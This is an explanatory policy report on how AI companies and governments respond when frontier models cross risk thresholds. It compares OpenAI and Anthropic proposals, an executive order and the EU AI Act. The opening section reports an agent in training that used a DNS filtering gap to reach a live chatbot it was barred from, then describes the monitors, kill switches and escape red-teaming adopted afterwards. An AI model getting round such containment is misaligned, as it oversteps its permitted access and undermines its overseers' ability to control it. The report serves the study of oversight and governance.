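OpenAI's broadest pause of the year followed a safeguard failure. On 20 September, an agent in training was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used that gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

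日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's safety measures, reports that the monitoring system detected the incident within 15 minutes, a person started checking three minutes later, and the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed.

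OpenAI had already strengthened its controls after the Hugging Face attack, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concluded that those improvements had been insufficient. OpenAI's safety argument had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did, according to the company's incident report, quoted in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it.

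OpenAI stopped the affected training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out more attacks on its own system to look for other gaps. The company says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the system that came out of these incidents. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. As 日本時事新聞 describes them, the main changes in research were:

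- Frontier training runs without a live internet connection, behind several separate barriers. After the September incident OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.
- Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, so that engineers can find weaknesses first.
- Monitors check everything frontier models produce, and stop the work automatically if a model reaches the internet.
- A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the Control Room itself fails, the output stops too.

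The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. In September, deciding what to do may have taken much of the two and a half hours, and a faster switch would not shorten that. The automatic stop should help more, provided the monitor detects the escape. Staff use is also harder to contain than research, because a model at that stage can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. For staff use, OpenAI relies on alignment, classifiers and monitoring.

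None of the capability levels in OpenAI's framework would have required this pause, because the model had not suddenly become more capable. A conditional commitment should therefore also cover failed safeguards, so that if a barrier the safety argument depends on turns out not to work, training stops until the company has repaired and retested it. OpenAI moved in this direction on 28 September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper called full safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star".

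### Whether companies should judge themselves

The best argument for letting companies set their own tiers is that they can act quickly on information nobody else has. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra and told the public within a day of deciding that the model might be Critical. An American agency would normally spend at least a month just collecting comments on a proposed rule. The UK institute, which has more technical staff than most regulators, needed five months to build a range that the new models solved on their first attempt. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

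But a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026, and OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework the same month a model first approached the top level. There are good reasons to revise a document written before such models existed, but the people revising it know which models are about to cross a threshold and how much money depends on those models.

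Safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI put the computing cost of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent, The Next Web reported, so a rival without it could get roughly a fifth more work from the same chips. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares on the stock market. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and its call for limits that all developers share. Such limits would also restrict OpenAI's rivals, but the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would show that its safeguards were good enough to pass it.

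Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's summer pause by saying that it didn't need to pause itself. It argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary. METR was less sure about those safeguards when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October.

By late November Anthropic had become more cautious. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its scaling policy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was criticising the company at the time for racing towards AI that can build itself. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company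 had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

A company preparing to go public gives up income when it holds back its best products, so holding them back is better evidence of restraint than a promise. This restraint is still narrower than the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, which covered development as well as deployment. A pause on general release does not by itself stop Anthropic from training stronger models or using them internally, where they can speed up its research.

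There is little systematic evidence on whether companies keep their promises. The best-known scores concern the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which were broader than the threshold policies. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* gives an average of 53 per cent for 16 companies, with individual scores from 17 to 83 per cent. The companies averaged 62 per cent on red teaming but 17 per cent on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. The low scores on weight security may partly reflect justified secrecy, but they matter here because filters don't prevent misuse of a stolen model.

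No comparable scorecard exists for the threshold policies. An assessor would need to know when each company first suspected that a model had crossed a threshold, which safeguards the company required at that time, and whether it used or released the model before those safeguards were ready. Companies rarely publish the date of that first suspicion. OpenAI did for Astra, so outsiders can reconstruct the order of events and question it.

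California's law makes some of these promises enforceable, because large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. But a company can choose what goes into its compliance document. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its duties under California's law and the EU's AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for models used only internally, certain risks from a model getting around human oversight. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce. The promise to protect a Critical model during development matters most before release, when the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers fewer risks.

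## What governments may do when a model crosses a threshold

Companies can rewrite the rules they set for themselves, so a government that wants a threshold to be binding has to decide what it will do when a model crosses it. In its 2023 comment to NTIA, Anthropic proposed verifying that a model below the risk threshold complies with existing safety standards and then deploying it. For a model above the threshold with insufficient safeguards, it proposed halting deployment, notifying regulators so that they can review the model immediately, and working out what safeguards the model needs before allowing its release.

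### The case the 2023 rule leaves out

The rule halts only models whose safeguards fall short, so a developer may presumably release a model that is above the threshold but has adequate safeguards, though the rule does not mention this case. That case is likely to be the usual one, because a company that wants to sell a dangerous model will nearly always say it has made the model safe. The rule's effect therefore depends on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

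Anthropic did not say who would judge the safeguards. The halt comes before the notice to regulators, which suggests that the developer would assess its own safeguards, stop, and then tell the government. But the last step, deciding on safeguards before "allowing deployment", suggests that an official would decide.

Suppose a model has crossed a threshold for cyberattacks, and its filters stop 90 per cent of harmful requests. The company thinks this is enough, but an outside tester thinks it should be 99 per cent. If the company decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it releases the model, and the regulator may never hear about the disagreement, because the company has to notify it only when safeguards are insufficient. This adds little to the policies that companies already have. If the regulator decides, every model above the threshold needs an official's agreement before release,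 which is in effect a licence.

A legislature could partly close this gap with little added burden by requiring notice whenever a model crosses the threshold, even if the developer considers its safeguards adequate. The regulator would then have a fixed period to object.

The rule also stops only deployment, so a company could keep training a model with bad safeguards and use it internally. Anthropic's proposed register of large training runs would have partly addressed this by requiring developers to describe their safety plans and their procedures for halting a run, although neither would have needed government approval.

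### Seven measures, from mild to severe

Governments have more choices than allowing or halting a release. In rough order of how much freedom the developer loses, they can require or impose:

1. Notice. The developer tells the government, and perhaps anyone affected, that a model has crossed a threshold or caused an incident.
2. Mandatory testing. The developer must let officials or licensed evaluators examine the model, but it still decides what to do with the results.
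3. Required safeguards. The developer may release the model only with certain protections, such as misuse filters or stronger security for its weights.
4. Restricted access. Only some people may use the model, such as vetted security researchers.
5. Blocked release. Nobody outside the company may use it until the developer fixes the problem.
6. Withdrawal. The developer must take back a model that customers already use.
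7. Limits on training or internal use. The developer may not build the model, or may not use it to build the next one.

This order doesn't closely match what the measures cost companies. A company might lose more by restricting a model to 50 customers for a year than by delaying its release for three weeks. A government also can't always move to a stricter measure when a milder one fails. Withdrawal does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies will remain in use, so a government can restrict an open model effectively only before its release.

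Governments can use a cruder threshold for a milder measure. When dangerous models are rare, most of the models a test flags are safe. Banning all of them would be hard to defend, but asking their developers to do more testing would be reasonable. But even a notification requirement needs a clear trigger. Khan points out that a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

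### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a threshold but requires almost no response when a model crosses it. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of cyber capability and decide the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also told them to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will use it early.

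The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. If those partners receive it two months before the public, officials could see it as much as three months before public release. But officials can't require the developer to change anything, and a developer can release its model without taking part. Under the order, this section also can't be read as authorising any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

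The order makes more sense as a way to protect likely victims than as a way to restrain developers. It told agencies to strengthen the government's own systems and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. If officials and partners get a powerful hacking model a few weeks early, they can use it to find and fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them. But a month's warning would do much less against a model that helped people make biological weapons, a risk the order's threshold does not cover.

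Federal policy remained voluntary in the autumn. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the September agreement between the White House and six companies covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

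### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its blueprint on the day Trump signed the order. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the centre had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would examine the model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

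The publication duty would put some pressure on developers, because a company that released a model against the centre's advice would have to disclose this to its customers, insurers and future opponents in court. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate. But OpenAI's plan goes no further than the second measure on the list above, and OpenAI would still decide when to release its own products.

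Khan compares the result to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. She thinks it could work for most risks but is weakest for catastrophes, because publishing a warning about a model does not prevent its release.

OpenAI has since asked for more. In September its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called on governments in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to establish shared safety standards for when AI development should slow or stop. Lehane also wanted developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing. The post does not propose giving an agency the power to stop a model. In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*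 that the essay named no government role and no means of enforcement.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act against a developer, but only for one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
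- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards active.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying more covered models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to sue the developer and let a court decide the remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, it could impose a temporary remedy that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

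These remedies come later than Anthropic's summary of the plan suggests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. In an essay with the same title, Dario Amodei argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. He has also compared the system to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. But in the framework, the system card is due when the developer deploys the model, the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and the ban applies to further models. A developer that had broken no other rule could therefore release one dangerous model before the agency had grounds to act.

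The limits on discretion would also prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Suppose a classified government test showed that a model could disable a power grid, but the developer and its evaluator, who had not seen that test, both rated the risk low. If the paperwork was in order and the evaluator was qualified, no violation would have occurred. Anthropic says a government body could eventually do the independent evaluation itself, which would solve this problem but give the government more of the discretion that the framework is meant to limit.

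Anthropic presents these measures as options that legislators can combine. Its definite proposals are a ban on false statements, protection for whistleblowers, and civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and global revenue. A legislature could start by adopting only those, without creating any power to stop a release.

### Amodei's November plan

By the end of November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to intervene much earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he thought companies needed to slow down enough to develop the technology safely.

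*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes Amodei's proposal. Companies would assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block training, internal use or commercial release, but it would have to follow a defined administrative process. Parekh reports that Amodei included internal models because a model can go wrong or be stolen even if it is never on sale.

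He also proposed a waiting period before a significantly more capable model could help improve future ones, to prevent full recursive self-improvement with no human involved. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), an earlier post in the same newsletter, cites a Reuters report that the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, during which the new model can still do safety and security work.

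Such a wait would slow AI research without stopping it. If a company trained a stronger model every 120 days and had to wait 90 days each time, its researchers would have the newest model for the last 30 days of each cycle and the previous one for the rest. The wait would be hard to enforce because the line between safety work and capability work is unclear. For example, a model that writes better software for monitoring experiments may speed up every experiment the company runs. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees would help, because they could see what the model was doing.

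The last part of the plan would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies spend on research into new capabilities. He now prefers capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching improvements in safety and security, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh thinks this comes close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even if no disaster was imminent.

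Many decisions remain open, including what counts as "significantly greater" capability and who would run the agency. Anthropic also stands to gain from the plan, which would require rivals to take steps that Anthropic has already begun taking. But the plan would also let an official stop Anthropic's own training, which none of the company's earlier proposals did.

### The European Union's powers

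The European Union already has several of the powers that Americans are debating. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

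The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office handles most of the enforcement. The office can demand documents, and it can require access to a model to evaluate it directly or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $2 billion in turnover could face a fine of $60 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in New York.

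These powers extend to the sixth measure on the list, but the Act lets a company put its model on the European market without waiting for permission and deal with the AI Office afterwards. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies place on that market, so it has much less effect on a model that a laboratory in California uses only for its own research.

### One model under each design

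The differences are easier to see with an invented example. A company that earns $2 billion a year from AI finishes training a model on 1 March, having used 6 × 10^25 operations. The company's tests show that the model can break into well-protected networks. The model's filters stop 90 per cent of harmful requests, which the company considers adequate. The company wants to use the model for its own research immediately, give it to selected customers on 1 April and release it to everyone on 1 May. Outside testers start on 1 March, need 75 days, and conclude on 15 May that the safeguards are inadequate. For this example, the deadline under OpenAI's design is assumed to be 60 days.

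| Design | Research use from 1 March | Public release on 1 May | After the finding on 15 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 rule, developer judges safeguards | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| 2023 rule, regulator judges safeguards | Allowed | Halted until the regulator is satisfied | Halted until the company adds safeguards |
| Executive Order 14409 | Allowed | Allowed | No new power to act |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Allowed | Allowed, because the deadline passed on 30 April | The centre can recommend changes |
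| Anthropic's framework | Allowed | Allowed, with a system card | An agency can seek fines, a ban on further models or limits on this one |
| Amodei's November plan | Government may block it, and research on stronger models must wait until between 30 April and 30 May | Government may block it | Government may block or restrict it |
| EU AI Act | Mostly outside the Act | Allowed unless the Commission acts first | The Commission can require fixes, restrict the model or recall it |

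Under most of the designs, the public gets the model two weeks before anyone outside the company finishes testing it. If the testers needed only 25 days, officials under the executive order would know about the problem before the selected customers received the model, but the company could still release it. In the same case, OpenAI's design would make the company publish the finding, and many customers might then avoid the model. Anthropic's would give the agency a critical evaluation to act on as soon as the company deployed the model.

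The result also depends on the kind of danger and on whether the company plans to release the model. If the model were good at biology instead of hacking, the executive order would not apply to it. If the company never planned to release it, Amodei's plan is the only one here that would clearly let the government stop its use. OpenAI's blueprint provides for periodic outside assessments of internal models, and Anthropic's framework would include unusually risky ones in a company's risk reports, but neither would let an agency shut down a model before release.

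### The restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the US government issued a directive barring foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's frontier models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restriction has since ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also had a restricted release.

The order gave agencies until 1 August to set the government's own threshold, and the directive came before that deadline. The directive would also have needed some other legal basis, because the order's section on frontier models creates only a voluntary framework. A developer reading the order on 11 June could not have predicted the restriction.

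Barring people by nationality is also a poor match for a capability threshold. It would leave an American criminal with access to the model but cut off a security researcher at a hospital in an allied country. It may make sense if the main worry is that a foreign government will use or copy the model. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities may have to start checking them or close the model to everyone. AI laboratories employ many researchers from abroad, so a strict ban could also exclude people who work on the model's safety.

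A published threshold would have let others test the decision, though it would not have made the decision right. Anthropic could have argued that its models fell below the threshold, or that a rival's model exceeded it and remained available. Nobody can make either argument if the threshold is secret or does not exist. OpenAI, by contrast, published its definition of Critical before applying the label to Astra, so outside testers could later judge whether the evidence supported the label.

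Governments will sometimes have to act before they have a suitable threshold, since a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. An emergency power could let them do this if it required officials to give at least a summary of their reasons, covered every model with the same ability and expired unless a court upheld it. Anthropic's suggestion of temporary remedies is close to this, and would also have given officials a lawful way to act quickly while limiting how long an unexplained restriction could last.

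### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, likewise describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic and notes that Amodei wants the government to apply his proposals to every frontier company. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can more easily pay for lawyers and auditors and withstand months of delay than a small one, so it may welcome rules that are expensive for everybody. Khan compares audits and compulsory evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier.

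Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this objection by using revenue and spending thresholds to exempt smaller companies. A power to block models would also first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. If Anthropic wanted only to burden rivals, it could have proposed requiring paperwork that its own staff already produce.

But the exemption does not help a company about to outgrow it. Anthropic would also still have more influence than most over the tests used to decide which models to block. Amodei chose a 14-day wait for Anthropic and a much longer one for everybody, which shows how competition affects what the company will do alone. Legislators can take the proposal seriously without letting its author write the thresholds, but they would need their own experts, published methods and a way for smaller companies and outside scientists to object.

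### Slower innovation

In his June essay, Amodei himself made a good case against early regulation. He acknowledged that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thought laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless work while missing the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure first, and proposed binding limits after its Mythos Preview model had shown that AI posed a serious threat to computer security.

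Holding back a model has drawbacks even when there is better evidence of danger. It may delay a useful drug, leave a security flaw unfixed for longer or help China catch up. Parekh summarises Amodei as saying that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If a compulsory wait set them back by one month per model and they trained three models a year, they would lose three months of their lead each year, assuming Chinese progress continued unchanged.

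Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. This is true only to the extent that Chinese companies depend on American work rather than their own discoveries. Amodei would combine domestic limits with stricter controls on chips, data centres and model theft. If Congress adopted the limits without the controls, the objection about China would be considerably stronger.

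The cost also depends on the measure. A two-month test that runs while a company prepares its product may cause no delay, but a block on training leaves expensive chips idle or moves them to less valuable work. This is a good reason to block training only for models that have crossed a high threshold and to use testing much more widely.

### Political misuse

A government that can block models can use that power to threaten companies that criticise it or favour companies whose owners support it. The threat may work even if officials never carry it out, because a company waiting for approval has a reason to stay on good terms with them. In his June essay, Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His November plan would require a defined process to prevent secretive judgments.

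Courts are probably the best protection, but they are slow, and judges may defer to the government on national security. Limiting the agency to listed violations is more predictable, but it creates the problem described above with the power-grid test. One compromise would let the agency act on its own evidence for perhaps 30 days, then require it to persuade a court or an independent panel with security clearances. A legislature could also separate the people who run the tests from those who decide on the remedy.

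Refusing to create such a power does not prevent misuse, because a government may restrict models without a statute written for the purpose, as the June directive shows. A clear law could give companies more protection than they have now if it also stopped officials from using other powers to get around it.

### Liability as an alternative

Another option is to let companies release the models they choose and hold them liable for any harm those models cause. This leaves the decision to the developer, which usually knows more about its model than a regulator does. It also avoids creating an official whom companies could lobby to block a rival's product.

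A company can't pay for damage that far exceeds its own worth, and no payment can undo deaths. Suppose a release would earn $300 million and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the release is a bad idea. But a company worth $20 billion can lose at most that amount, so its expected loss is only $200 million and its owners can still expect to profit from the release.

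Liability works better for smaller and more frequent harms, but the law must still settle who is responsible. In 2023 Anthropic opposed placing all liability on developers and wanted courts to consider how much a customer had changed the model and what the model was used for. OpenAI's blueprint would preserve accountability for severe harms without a blanket exemption. Khan objects that this makes liability depend on the size of the harm, when it usually depends on whether the company was careless. The blueprint does not specify who could sue or whether following the federal rules would be a defence.

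Liability and the power to block a model can support each other. If a company ignores a government evaluator's warning, a court could treat that as evidence of carelessness. Under Anthropic's framework, compliance would not make a company immune from state law, and Amodei took the same position in November. If compliance did give immunity, a company that passed a weak test could be better protected than if there were no test.

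### When the tester misses its deadline

OpenAI has a legitimate reason for letting developers go ahead when the centre misses its deadline. An agency with no deadline could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. But Khan argues that automatic permission reverses the usual logic of precaution, since the requirement weakens as the centre gets busier.

Suppose the centre has two teams, each of which needs 50 days per model. Together they can test about 14 models a year. If developers submit 20, about six will be released untested or only partly tested, and these may not be the six safest. A developer that expected a bad result could improve its chances of avoiding a full test by submitting its model when several others were waiting. It could also answer the testers' questions slowly, unless the law paused the testing period while they waited for answers.

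OpenAI would begin the compulsory system only after the centre had enough capacity, which reduces the problem at the start, but the problem would return if the number of models grew faster than the staff. An automatic ban is no better, since an underfunded agency would then hold back safe products, and a hostile government could block a company by cutting the agency's budget. Khan's suggestion of a time-limited extension avoids both extremes. The government could also allow a limited release to vetted customers during the extension, which would reduce the cost of the delay to the developer and make any harm easier to contain.

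### Preempting state law

Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute that replaces state rules on the same subject. Developers have an interest in preemption because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. States also have less access to classified information than the federal government, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

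The dispute is largely about timing. OpenAI's blueprint would build a federal system from the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and then preempt state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. Khan warns that Congress could pass the preemption clause in a day, but the tests, standards and qualified assessors might take years to put in place. California's law is already in force, so if Congress displaced it before the federal system worked, developers would temporarily have fewer duties than they have now.

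OpenAI's text would allow preemption once the federal framework is "in place", which could happen on paper long before anyone can run the tests. Anthropic sets a stricter condition, opposing preemption unless federal law is at least as strong as its own proposals. Even then, it would limit preemption to specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. Parekh reports that Amodei said in November that federal law should mainly be a floor, so states could go further in most areas. Differing state laws would complicate compliance for Anthropic, though a company that already does more than the law requires has less to fear from strict states than its competitors do.

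The boundary would cause problems under either approach. In September Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, including one requiring risk assessments and independent audits of companion chatbots that children use. That one is a child-protection law, but it regulates AI models with the same tools as a frontier safety law. If Congress preempted state rules on "the same frontier safety risks", as OpenAI's blueprint puts it, a company might argue that some of these duties no longer applied, and courts could take years to decide.

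The Obernolte-Trahan discussion draft covers incident reporting, as Khan notes, as well as the testing centre, its licensed auditors and its fees. In the same week as the draft, and eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic wrote that a power to block dangerous deployments would go beyond existing proposals in Congress, presumably including this one. The draft also raises a timing problem, because its section on the centre would expire after three years. If that section were combined with permanent preemption, the states could lose their authority and then be left without the federal replacement.

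Congress could avoid gaps in oversight by making preemption of state laws conditional. The state laws would stay in force until an independent body, such as the Government Accountability Office, confirmed that the federal centre was testing models and enforcing its rules. They would apply again if the centre closed or lost most of its funding. Developers would have to follow two sets of rules during the transition, but the three state laws are similar enough that the extra cost should be modest.

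Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Democrats would try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of inaction. In 2025, Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but states kept passing them.
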